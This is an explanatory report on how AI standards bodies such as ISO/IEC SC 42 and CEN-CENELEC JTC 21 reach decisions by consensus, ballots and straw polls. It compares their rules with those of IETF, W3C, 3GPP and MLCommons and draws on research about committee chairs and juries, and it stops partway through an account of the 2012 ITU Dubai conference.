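# Consensus and voting in AI standards bodies

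## What AI standards bodies decide and where voting comes in

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as using a term, running a process or measuring a property. Standards bodies write these documents, and several now work on artificial intelligence. Most give their members formal votes, which are counted and binding under the body's rules. But the people who draft a standard usually try to settle its content by consensus, which means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned.

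*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) sorts standards by purpose into terminology, process and management, measurement and testing, and interfaces (which let, for example, a phone from one maker connect to a network from another). AI standards began mostly with terminology and have since moved towards process and management, with a guide to risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for running an organisation's AI management system (ISO/IEC 42001). Standards are mostly voluntary, but policymakers can make one binding by referring to it in regulation (Fort, 2024).

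The EU stopped a little short of that in its AI Act, in force since August 2024. For example, Article 17 requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a quality management system. Lawmakers wrote the duty in general terms and left the detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that it meets the part of the law that the standard covers. A company can take a different approach, but it must then prove without that presumption that its approach meets the law. Most will probably prefer the standard, so the wording a committee agreed on becomes, in practice, a good part of what the law requires.

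*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Commission requested standards in ten areas. The work was assigned to JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. If the standards are not delivered or are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead. One standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has now completed the process. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

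Committees have been slow to agree on the other standards, which has helped delay parts of the law itself. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, to August 2028, citing the late standards as one reason, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wants more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

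### Countries, companies and individuals

The most basic difference between standards bodies is who can be a member.

| Body | Members | Who can vote, and on what |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (AI, worldwide) | Countries, through national bodies | National bodies, on new projects, committee decisions and complete drafts |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (AI, Europe) | Countries, through national bodies | National bodies, on new projects, committee decisions and complete drafts |
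| ETSI (telecoms and digital technology, Europe) | Mostly companies, with public authorities, universities and associations | Members, on technical and organisational questions; national bodies, on full European Standards |
| ITU-T (standards arm of a UN agency) | States; companies and universities join with fewer rights | States, when a question comes to a formal vote |
| IEEE SA (engineering, US-based) | Individuals and companies | Those who join the ballot group for a draft, on that draft |
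| 3GPP (mobile networks) | Companies and other organisations, through regional standards bodies | Members, on technical questions where consensus fails and on who chairs |
| W3C (the web) | Companies and other organisations | One vote per organisation, as a last resort |
| IETF (internet protocols) | No formal membership; individuals take part | Nobody votes on a standard; chairs judge "rough consensus" |

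This report includes W3C and IETF for contrast. W3C's *Decision making*, a 2004 summary, describes the formal vote as a fallback for groups that cannot reach consensus, while IETF groups have no such fallback. Consensus and voting are less distinct in the United States, where standards developers following the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) demonstrate consensus partly by holding a vote.

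The main worldwide committee for AI standards is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1. JTC 1 is the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards organisations. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is ANSI, which means that ANSI runs its paperwork and manages its projects. Each country takes part through a national body, such as BSI for Britain or DIN for Germany, and has one vote.

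A national body chooses how involved to be in a committee. As a P-member (P for participating), it must contribute to meetings and vote on every question formally put to the committee. As an O-member, or observer, it receives the documents and may comment and attend. Under the current edition of ISO and IEC's joint rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a P-member that misses a ballot on a new project or a complete draft gets a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it automatically becomes an O-member. O-members can still vote on the complete draft and the final text, as can every other national body, even one with no status in the committee.

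Committees assign most of the drafting to working groups and appoint a convenor to lead each one. A working group consists mainly of experts appointed by the P-members. The experts act in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their country, and the convenor must also set national positions aside. The group operates by consensus and sends its recommendations to the committee.

Some organisations take part without a vote. ISO calls them liaisons, and for SC 42 they include the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Liaisons can comment and send experts to working groups, and they can shape a standard by supplying text. For example, MLCommons, a liaison and a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a benchmark useful.

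### From proposal to publication

Suppose that Germany's national body wants SC 42 to write a standard on testing chatbots that give medical advice. It fills in a form, justifies the project and nominates someone to lead it. The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over twelve weeks, on whether to take on the project. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, and at least four or five of the countries in favour, depending on the size of the committee, must also promise experts so that the project has people to work on it. A "no" vote without a written reason does not count.

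The next stages normally involve no vote. The experts in the working group write a working draft and revise it until they reach consensus. It then goes to the P-members and O-members as a committee draft, and they have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. If there are serious objections, it prepares further drafts until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus or the committee gives up. If there is doubt about consensus on a revised draft, the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough to send it to the next stage.

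An older guide by ISO, *Voting and membership in ISO*, has P-members voting on committee drafts as a matter of course. Under the 2026 Directives the secretariat circulates these drafts for consultation only. The routine ballot has gone from what ISO/IEC call the principal stage for taking national comments into account. (The 2026 edition is also the first single set of procedures for both organisations, so older accounts of how SC 42 works can mislead on details.)

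The next step is the enquiry ballot. All national bodies have twelve weeks to vote yes, no or abstain on the complete draft, and they can attach comments. The working group reviews the comments and revises the text where needed. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but the group makes technical changes, the chair can send it to a final ballot, a six-week vote on a text whose technical content can no longer change, or put the revised draft through another enquiry ballot. A draft that fails goes back to the committee, which can rework it, turn it into a more provisional document called a Technical Specification, or cancel the project. The only changes made at publication are corrections of errors.

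The regular ballots decide whether to start work on a standard and whether to publish it, and consensus governs most of what happens in between. Ballots also feed back into the text, through the comments and objections that national bodies submit with their votes. A national body may not cast a "yes" that depends on changes. If Germany objects to one clause of an enquiry draft, it can vote no and give technical reasons, or vote yes and hope that the working group takes up its comment.

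Ordinary committee business can also require a vote. When a question looks uncontroversial, the committee can circulate it for four weeks and treat silence as agreement. If even one P-member objects, the committee has to vote.

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A group that neither agrees nor votes may therefore lose the standard, an outcome that will suit some participants better than others.

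### Bodies devoted to AI safety

Governments and companies have also set up organisations that focus on the safety of advanced AI. Much of what they issue is guidance rather than standards in the ISO sense, though standards writers may draw on it later. These organisations often refer to consensus, but mostly do not make public how they establish it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute of a meeting in San Diego, lists "consensus areas", for example that evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they start. It also lists open questions on which the participants did not reach consensus, such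 as how flexible the templates for evaluation reports should be. The network later issued a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). There seems to be no public rule for how its members decide that they agree. They could vote, take the absence of objections as agreement, or rely on the judgement of the coordinator, a role that Britain holds in 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by large AI developers. According to its *Our mission*, an operating board of representatives from the member firms oversees it, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither document contains a voting rule. The Forum nonetheless presents one of its papers, on when a model's biological capabilities call for extra safeguards, as highlighting "emerging industry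 consensus". Perhaps a board of six sees no need for a voting rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether all six firms agreed or only some of them.

MLCommons is the exception, for at least part of its work. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure the performance of computer systems that train and run AI models, and the companies that submit results also sit on the committee that reviews them. Under the MLPerf rules as of 2024, the committee should first try to reach "grudging consensus". If it cannot, the submitters vote openly, with one vote per organisation. A simple majority decides between two options. With three or more, the committee compares the options in pairs, and an option that beats each of the others wins. If none does, the option whose worst defeat is smallest wins. A chair who has not submitted anything breaks ties. If no such person is able and willing to vote, a random number generator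 decides. Companies may vote even on disputes about their own results, on the reasoning that their competitors are on the committee too.

Voting rights in MLCommons as a whole depend on the class of membership. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists the fees from before an increase in June 2025. Large companies paid $90,000 a year and could vote, large government agencies and non-profits paid the same but could not vote, and academics could vote without paying a fee.

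These detailed rules are for performance benchmarks. MLCommons also has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, whose working group anyone can join, but there seems to be no comparably detailed public rule for settling disagreements within the group.

Under the MLPerf rules, participants discuss an issue first and vote only if discussion fails. 3GPP and W3C follow roughly the same order, and ISO and IEC have their own version of it at the committee stage. Participants know a vote is possible, which may affect what they agree to even when no vote is held. An expert who is holding out against everyone else may expect to lose a ballot and give way before anyone mentions one. Or ballots may be so slow or awkward to call that nobody takes them seriously, and the agreement would have been the same without them. Counting votes can't distinguish these situations because votes are rare in both.

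## How a chair judges that there is consensus

The chair of an ISO or IEC committee can judge that the P-members have reached consensus on a committee draft without counting votes. A national body that opposes the draft can try to convince the chair that its objection is serious enough to hold the draft back. If that fails, it can try to defeat the draft in the later ballot, but it will need allies to do so.

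### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition of consensus comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 2004 vocabulary for standards work. Clause 2.5.7 of the 2026 ISO/IEC Directives repeats the definition and adds notes on how committees should apply it.

Consensus starts with "general agreement". Guide 2 does not attach a percentage to this.

There must also be no "sustained opposition". Opposition is sustained if people express it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. A delegate's complaint to the convenor outside a meeting does not count, nor does a country's preference for other wording if it can accept the draft.

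The minutes matter because they are often the only lasting record of who objected. Only the people running a meeting may record it, and only if nobody present minds. They must destroy the recording once the minutes are final. They have four weeks to send out the minutes, which count as approved if nobody comments in the four weeks after that. A national body that finds its objection missing should therefore comment within that second period.

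The opposition has to concern "substantial issues", a term the Directives don't define. It presumably covers whether software that never learns from data counts as AI, but not the order of the examples in an annex.

The vaguest phrase is "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership decides case by case whose interests are concerned, and there is no test for which part of them is important. The interests might be those of countries, industries, or groups such as workers and consumers. For example, on a standard for AI in hiring, a chair could reasonably treat trade unions as an important part of the interests concerned, although the European Trade Union Confederation has no vote in SC 42. Committees should treat comments from liaisons the same way as comments from national bodies. They should not assume that a liaison's refusal to back a draft is sustained opposition,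 but they may conclude that it is.

The rest of the definition requires a process in which the committee tries to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A chair who pushed a draft through without discussing the comments would not have consensus in this sense, even if hardly anyone had objected.

### From an objection to a decision

Clauses 2.5.4 to 2.5.7 cover what happens after the comment period on a committee draft closes. Within four weeks, the secretariat consults the chair and the project leader (the person in charge of the draft) and circulates the comments with a proposal for what to do next. It can propose discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised version, or sending the draft on to the enquiry ballot.

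If the secretariat proposes anything other than a meeting, any two P-members can force one by disagreeing within eight weeks. If the meeting ends without agreement, the secretariat has twelve weeks to circulate a further draft that includes any decisions made there. Members then have at least another eight weeks to comment, and the cycle can repeat.

Two countries can't stop a draft in this way, but they can slow it down. Even an online meeting of a working group normally needs four weeks' notice. With twelve weeks for redrafting and eight for comments, one extra round can take about five and a half of the 36 months that a project normally has.

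In ISO and IEC, the responsibility for judging whether there is consensus rests "entirely with the leadership", meaning the chair and the committee manager, with the project leader if necessary. ISO/IEC recommend that the leadership first assess whether an important part of the interests concerned sustains the opposition. If not, the leadership records the objection and carries on with the draft. If so, it must try in good faith to resolve the objection. The attempt does not have to succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

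This is hard to reconcile with the definition. If consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, a chair who finds such opposition, fails to resolve it and goes ahead does not strictly have consensus. The introduction to the Directives also describes consensus as requiring "the resolution of substantial objections", which an objector could quote against the chair. But clause 2.5.7 is more detailed, and most chairs would probably follow it.

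Under the clause, the leadership should also consider whether it can resolve the opposition without damaging the agreement that already exists on the rest of the document. If not, it records the opposition and continues. The wording is poor and could be read the opposite way, but this is presumably what it means. A chair can therefore ask whether a concession would win over more of the committee than it would lose. If meeting one country's objection would cause five others to object, the chair has a good reason to leave the text unchanged.

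If there is doubt about consensus on a revised draft, the chair can use the two-thirds vote of the P-members, although the committee must still make every attempt to resolve the negative votes. The chair cannot use this vote for a first committee draft. Clause 2.5.7 does not give any member the right to demand the vote, and a chair who feels sure of the consensus can go ahead without it.

The chair can also skip the committee stage, after the convenor or project leader has checked that the experts in the working group agree. In that case, the draft reaches the enquiry ballot without anyone having judged whether the P-members have reached consensus. The chair should not skip the stage if doing so could compromise consensus or the quality of the document, but the chair makes that decision too.

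Once a draft is out for the enquiry ballot or the final ballot, the test of sustained opposition no longer applies, and an objection counts as a vote under that ballot's thresholds. A country with an important concern that few others share therefore has more to gain from raising it early, while a chair can still give it extra weight.

### Three objectors out of 25

Suppose a committee has 25 P-members and its draft defines "AI system" broadly enough to include software that follows rules written by hand. Three national bodies want to limit the definition to systems that learn from data. They say so at a minuted meeting and again when the revised draft comes out.

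One chair might reason that three countries are only 12% of the members, and that companies and regulators in the other 22 seem content. Several of those 22 agreed to the draft because the definition was broad, so narrowing it would create new objections. This chair concludes that the opposition does not come from an important part of the interests concerned, records the opposition in the minutes and sends the draft to the enquiry ballot.

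Another chair might notice that most of the companies that make rule-based industrial software are in the three objecting countries. Those companies would bear much of the cost of a broad definition, so this chair treats them as an important part of the interests concerned. The committee meets, tries out an exemption for simple rule-based software and circulates a new draft. The three countries may accept it. If they don't, the chair can still record their opposition and move on, but by then half a year has passed and the text may have changed in their favour.

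Both chairs have followed the Directives. The first mainly counted countries, and the second mainly considered who would be affected. The term "concerned interests" is loose enough to allow either approach, so it would be difficult to show afterwards that one of the chairs was wrong.

A vote under the two-thirds fallback would leave much less room for judgement. If all 25 members vote and only the three object, the draft passes with 88% support. The objectors would need nine "no" votes to stop it, so they would have to find six more countries. Abstentions don't count, so three "no" votes could be enough, but only if no more than eight members voted. The three objectors would therefore much rather have the second chair's judgement than a vote.

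### Why working groups recommend by consensus

Most disagreements about wording come up earlier, in the working groups, which have to operate by consensus. The Directives do not explain this requirement, but one reason may be that a vote among the experts would favour whoever could afford to send the most people. Unless the committee sets a limit, one country may send ten experts while another sends one.

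A majority of experts also can't commit their countries to anything. At a committee meeting, only the head of a national delegation, or someone the head has designated, can cast the country's vote. If a convenor sends the committee a text that a large minority of the experts dislike, their national bodies may well raise the same objections. The experts lose little by trying to settle the matter first, and they usually know more about it than the delegates do.

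The Directives give convenors much less guidance on judging consensus than they give chairs. The same definition applies, and objections at a minuted working group meeting can count as sustained opposition. But if a fallback vote is needed, only the committee's P-members can vote. A convenor who is unsure can ask for a show of hands, but the result has no formal effect.

In Europe, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee produced a document called *Best practice for JTC 21 Working Groups* in March 2025. It is meant to improve how the groups work together, particularly in meetings with many experts. The secretariat supplies it only on request, so outsiders can't easily check whether it gives any advice on judging consensus.

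The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation about JTC 21 for national officials, lists the large number of experts with no experience of drafting standards as one of the committee's difficulties. It also describes the secretariat as paying "extraordinarily close attention" to consensus building. When a group still cannot reach consensus, its parent committee can decide the matter. Under CEN-CENELEC rules, joint committees such as JTC 21 decide by simple majority, with one vote per country.

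### Neutrality and appointment

Because so much depends on the chair's judgement, the Directives require chairs, like convenors, to set aside any national position. A chair cannot also be a delegate to the same committee and has no vote. Evenly split members have to keep discussing, because the chair can't break the tie. Chairs must also make sure that everyone at a meeting understands the views expressed and that members can see each decision in writing before they confirm it.

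These duties are mostly about countries, and the clauses on chairs and convenors do not mention loyalty to an employer, though ISO and IEC's codes of conduct also apply. National bodies are supposed to nominate people who already have a role and a good reputation in the sector. In AI, such people will often work for an employer with a stake in the standard.

A subcommittee's secretariat nominates the chair, and the parent committee must approve the nomination by a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. For SC 42, the secretariat is ANSI and the parent committee is JTC 1. ISO/IEC encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but do not require them to. A chair can serve for up to six years, or up to nine with extensions. Finding successors seems to be a concern, since ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) decided that its subcommittees must report on succession planning every year.

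The committee itself appoints the convenors of its working groups, for terms of up to three years and with no limit on the number of terms. When a term ends, the committee manager must invite other candidates. If there is a contest, the committee holds a ballot and the candidate with the most votes wins. A convenor can therefore serve much longer than a chair, and can win without a majority against two or more rivals.

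Other standards bodies choose their chairs differently. At 3GPP, the members of a working group elect the chair every two years, by secret ballot if the election is contested. A candidate needs a letter of support from the member organisation they represent. To win in the first round, they need the votes of 71% of the members present and voting. The chair and vice-chair normally can't come from the same region or group of companies. At the IETF, senior officials called area directors appoint the chairs. The area directors are selected by a nominating committee, whose members are drawn at random from volunteers.

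### Appeals

A P-member that thinks the chair misjudged consensus can appeal within eight weeks of the decision. An appeal against SC 42 goes first to JTC 1, then to the technical management board that oversees the committees, and then to the organisation's governing board, whose decision is final. The P-member has to argue that the committee broke the rules, or that what it did is bad for international trade or for public concerns such as safety, health or the environment.

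To be eligible, an appeal about a draft must also involve a question of principle, or the draft's content must be something that could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. The three objectors in the example would probably fail if they argued only that the chair had underestimated them. They would have a better case if the chair had refused to let them speak, or had left their objection out of the minutes.

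The committee continues work on the draft during an appeal, up to and including the final ballot, so members may approve the text before anyone rules on the appeal. Liaisons and individual experts have no right of appeal under these provisions. A trade union or consumer group that thinks a chair ignored it would have to persuade a national body to appeal on its behalf.

### Who holds the posts, and whether it matters

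The most detailed research on who becomes a chair covers 3GPP and the IETF rather than ISO. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, collected 310,685 attendance records for about 43,000 people and compared working group chairs with meeting attendees. The records go back to 1999 at 3GPP and 1994 at the IETF. The table shows some of their results for 2014 to 2017.

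| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for one of the 20 most active companies | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Work for one of the five most active | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Live in China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Live in Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| Live in North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| Average number of earlier meetings | 57 | 113 | 11 | 33 |

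Large companies hold far more than their share of chair posts, but their employees also tend to have more experience. To separate the effect of employer from that of experience, Baron and Kanevskaia compared each new chair with the other people who had attended the year before and so could plausibly have got the job. They did this for 110 appointments at 3GPP and 585 at the IETF. Experience strongly predicted appointment at both. At 3GPP, working for a top company made no significant difference after they allowed for experience and expertise. At the IETF, people from the top five companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) still had an advantage.

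Some of that advantage might come from talent that attendance records don't show, since large companies can hire the best engineers. Baron and Kanevskaia therefore also followed people who changed employers, to check whether the same person became more likely to get a post after joining a top company. They found this at the IETF but not at 3GPP. Companies might also recruit people who are already about to become chairs, so the researchers repeated the test with mergers and spin-offs, where people get a new employer without being hired individually. The IETF effect remained, but the evidence for it was weaker, significant only at the 10% level.

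This is surprising, because IETF participants are supposed to act as individuals, while 3GPP participants openly represent companies. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's rules for balancing interests may allow merit to count for more. ISO and IEC also ask most of their experts to act in a personal capacity. The IETF's example suggests that this does not by itself stop employers from mattering, though the comparison is loose because ISO's experts are appointed nationally.

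Governments have worried more about which countries lead committees than about which companies do. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* reports that China has increased its leadership positions in ISO and IEC technical committees between five and 17 times over the past few decades, while the shares of some Western countries, including the United States, have levelled off or fallen. China's growth may have slowed towards the end of that period. Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* cites figures showing that China held the chair or vice-chair of 75 ISO and IEC technical bodies by the end of 2020, up from 73 a year earlier, while its secretariats fell from 88 to 75. Secretariats matter because they nominate the chairs.

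The figures also depend on how one counts. According to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, Chinese organisations held 20 chair and vice-chair posts at 3GPP around October 2021, more than those of any other country. The United States had 12 and South Korea seven. The 8% in the table is not directly comparable, because the table covers earlier years and classifies people by where they live. An engineer in Stockholm who works for Huawei would count as European in the table and presumably as Chinese in SESEC's figures.

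It is less clear how much influence the posts bring. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), a think tank's argument against US policies aimed at China, accepts that a chair can shape the agenda, the order of speakers and the way a meeting runs, but argues that holding such a position "does not equal power and influence". Baron and Kanevskaia think that chairs have considerable power, partly because they decide whether a group has reached consensus or needs to vote. But their data are about who gets the posts, and they did not test whether that affects the standards. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025), a study of W3C, measures an organisation's potential influence by its number of representatives in the working groups, and acknowledges that chairing a group may also have a significant effect.

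There are documented cases of chairs abusing their position. In 1982, the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable under antitrust law after volunteers, including the chair of a subcommittee, had used the society's authority against a competitor of one volunteer's employer. But when TruePosition sued Ericsson and others over the conduct of chairs at 3GPP, the governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI did not think the chair's decisions had broken their procedures. Such cases don't show how often an honest chair's judgement changes a text. Researchers could study this by comparing what working groups decide before and after a change of chair, preferably where the old chair left for reasons unrelated to any dispute in the group.

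## Straw polls and other informal counts

A chair or convenor who can't tell whether a group agrees can hold a straw poll, a non-binding count of opinion. People answer by raising their hands, clicking in an online poll or humming.

A straw poll can show where opinion lies. After an hour of argument about two definitions, a poll may show that nearly everyone prefers one of them, and that the three people who did most of the talking are the only ones who prefer the other. Once those three know they are a small minority, they may accept a minor change instead of holding out for a major one. The poll also gives the chair an idea of whether a formal vote would pass.

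In ISO and IEC, a working group's poll can be a poor guide to a later ballot, because each expert is counted in the poll but each country has one vote in the ballot. Suppose three countries send six experts each to a group and seven others send 12 in total. If the three large delegations like a draft and everyone else dislikes it, the draft wins the poll 18 to 12 but loses the ballot seven to three. A convenor can get a better forecast by asking for one answer per country.

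### Humming, hands and last-resort votes

The IETF is known for humming. The chair asks those in favour of a proposal to hum, then those against, and listens. Hums are hard to count, which is an advantage because the IETF has no formal members, so anyone could win a count by bringing colleagues. Resnick (2014) adds, in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, that a show of hands can give people the impression that the numbers decide.

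A hum also gives the chair some idea of how strongly people feel. A few loud hums for option A and many half-hearted ones for option B may mean that B's supporters could accept A. The chair might then start by asking for objections to A, even though B is more popular. Loudness is not a very reliable measure, since some people hum louder than others.

Resnick thinks a hum should start a discussion rather than end it. If a hundred people support a protocol, five warn that it will congest the network, and nobody answers them, the group does not have consensus. If the group has properly answered an engineer's objection, and the engineer then gets a hundred colleagues to repeat it without adding anything, the chair can still declare rough consensus. Resnick concedes that this would be a very hard call and that an appeal against it would be incredibly difficult to sort out.

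The IETF's formal rule is looser. RFC 2418, its 1998 guidelines for working groups, allows a group to determine consensus by a show of hands, by humming or by any other means it agrees on. According to the guidelines, 51% is not rough consensus and 99% is better than rough, but they set no threshold between the two. Resnick rejects the idea that any percentage can establish consensus. A reviewer of an early draft of Resnick's document complained, in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), that this position changed the IETF's practice instead of clarifying it.

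Resnick's document is only informational, so chairs do not have to follow it. *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, July 2026) proposed an update to the section of RFC 2418 on decisions. The update would have more authority than Resnick's document if the IETF approved it. Many IETF meetings are partly online, and chairs often use the meeting software's show-of-hands tool, which displays the numbers that humming was meant to hide.

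W3C's *Process Document* (2023) allows both straw polls and binding votes. A chair can use a straw poll to find out whether there is consensus on a possible decision. The group should vote on a matter of substance only after the chair concludes that discussion and compromise have failed and that it needs a vote to break the deadlock. The chair must then record the issue, the result and any formal objections.

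In 2017, W3C participants discussed a proposal to make the default one vote per participant instead of one per organisation. Alvestrand (2017), an engineer at Google, preferred whichever option would make it slower and more expensive to pack a group with supporters. A straw poll that counts everyone in the room can also be packed, but this achieves less if the chair treats the result only as a starting point.

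Practice in ISO working groups varies, because the Directives leave it largely to the convenor. The group that maintains the C++ programming language, which comes under the same joint committee as SC 42, uses a five-point scale from "strongly in favour" to "strongly against". This gives the convenor a count and a measure of how strongly people feel. SC 42's working groups don't publish their minutes, so outsiders can't tell how often they hold polls or what they ask.

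Straw polls at the IEEE aren't binding, but members often use them to test a motion before a binding vote. In the group that writes the Wi-Fi standards, a technical motion needs 75% support. A member whose wording gets only 60% in a straw poll knows to negotiate before proposing the motion.

### How the question affects the answer

A chair who asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?" will probably hear many objections, including from people who merely prefer something else. Resnick recommends asking instead whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. The choice of question could make the same group, with the same opinions, appear divided or nearly unanimous.

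The order of questions matters too. Resnick warns that more people may hum in favour of going ahead if the chair asks about support first than if the question follows some more negative ones. Some people also hum along with the crowd.

If the chair already senses consensus, a poll may discourage people in the minority from raising a problem that everyone else has missed. Resnick suggests that the chair instead describe the apparent consensus and ask for objections. If a poll is taken very early, people may not yet understand the options, and an expert who has publicly backed one of them may find it awkward to switch.

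With three or more options, the order can even determine the winner. Suppose 15 experts are choosing how an AI system should mark the images it generates. It could add a visible label, store the information in the file's metadata, or hide a watermark in the image itself. The experts are split into three equal groups:

- Five prefer the label, then metadata, then the watermark.
- Five prefer metadata, then the watermark, then the label.
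- Five prefer the watermark, then the label, then metadata.

The label beats metadata by ten to five, metadata beats the watermark by ten to five, and the watermark beats the label by ten to five. If the convenor polls two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends entirely on which two are polled first.

| First poll | Winner | Second poll | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
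| Label or metadata | Label | Label or watermark | Watermark |
| Metadata or watermark | Metadata | Metadata or label | Label |
| Watermark or label | Watermark | Watermark or metadata | Metadata |

The option the convenor leaves until last always wins, so a convenor who wants the watermark can get it without breaking any rule. The convenor may not realise that the order mattered.

The experts can manipulate the polls too. If the first poll is between the label and metadata, the five who like the label best can see that they will end up with the watermark, which they like least, if they vote for the label. If they vote for metadata instead, it beats the label by ten to five and then beats the watermark, so they get their second choice.

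If one option beats each of the others, it wins whatever the order of the polls, provided that people answer sincerely. A convenor can poll every pair before drawing a conclusion. In this example that would only reveal the deadlock, and even the MLPerf rule of choosing the option with the smallest defeat would produce a three-way tie. Asking which options people could not accept might help more. If nobody has a serious objection to the label, the group may have consensus on it even though ten of the 15 would prefer something else.

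### Whether people answer honestly

Most of the theory about polling before a vote comes from research on juries. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups vote on whether a jar was red or blue, instead of on a defendant's guilt. The red jar contained seven red balls and three blue ones, and the blue jar contained the reverse. Each participant privately saw one ball before voting. The experiment compared groups of three and six, majority rule and unanimity, and voting with and without a straw poll.

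Unanimity here meant that the group chose red only if everyone voted red. In a group of three, the vote of someone who has seen a blue ball matters only if both of the others vote red. If the others vote red because they saw red balls, the group has seen two red balls and one blue, and the probability that the jar is red is 70%. The person should therefore vote red, despite having seen a blue ball. But if people vote like this, their votes no longer show what they saw. In the experiment, between about a third and a half of participants who saw a blue ball voted red under unanimity when there was no straw poll.

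A straw poll can solve the problem by letting people share what they saw before they vote. In an experiment where each participant saw a ball, most reported it honestly. They had little reason to lie, since they all earned more if the group chose correctly.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) shows that jurors have reason to answer truthfully in a straw poll if their preferences are similar enough that they would all choose the same verdict after pooling their information. If they would still disagree, some may do better by lying.

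For example, suppose three people decide by majority. Two of them want to choose red if it is more likely than not, and the third wants to choose red only if the probability is at least 80%. The third person sees a red ball. There are three possibilities:

- If the others saw one red ball and one blue, the true probability of red is 70%. An honest report leads the group to choose red, which the third person does not want. A false report of a blue ball brings the apparent probability down to 30%, and the group chooses blue.
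- If the others both saw red, the true probability is about 93%. The third person wants red, and the group chooses it even after the lie.
- If the others both saw blue, the group chooses blue either way.

Lying therefore helps the liar in one case and leaves the liar no worse off in the others. A company is in a similar position if it wants more proof than its competitors do before a standard requires a new safety test. It might play down favourable results from its own trials.

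Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, found that full honesty is particularly hard to sustain under a unanimity rule, because it requires everyone to know that all members always want the same thing. Under majority rule, members who are unsure of each other's preferences can sometimes have reason to share everything they know even if their preferences differ. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but a group that lets one objector hold up its work for months comes fairly close to requiring it.

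People may be more honest than the theory predicts. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, ran a similar experiment with groups of nine, who could send each other messages freely instead of answering a poll. They varied the voting rule and gave some groups conflicting interests. Different rules led to different decisions when participants could not communicate. Communication reduced these differences and helped the groups choose better. Participants generally told the truth about what they had seen, even when their interests conflicted.

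It is not clear how much of this applies to standards committees. A jar is either red or blue, but there may be no correct answer to where AI ends and ordinary software begins. Companies and countries often want different things even when they agree on the facts, and some delegates have binding instructions. A committee can also rewrite its draft, which makes a poll part of the bargaining. A company that mildly dislikes a clause has a reason to claim it can't live with the clause, because doing so may win a concession.

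Experts in a working group, however, may meet for years and can check many of each other's technical claims. Being caught in a lie could harm them more than it would a student in a laboratory. Polls are probably more reliable on questions such as whether a test will run on existing equipment than on how much a member dislikes a draft. There seem to be no experiments on straw polls in real standards committees that would settle this.

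### The "temperature of the room" in Dubai

People in the experiments knew whether they were answering a poll or casting a vote, but delegates at a conference in Dubai in December 2012 found out how the chair would use their answers only after they had given them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had called the conference to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Its secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised "we will not vote on any issues", as HumanIPO, a technology news site, reported. The most divisive question was whether the treaty should deal with the internet. Russia proposed that it should, and the United Arab Emirates announced a document, backed by several other governments, that contained most of the controversial parts of Russia's proposal. Touré brokered a compromise that would keep the internet out of the treaty but mention it in a non-binding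 resolution.

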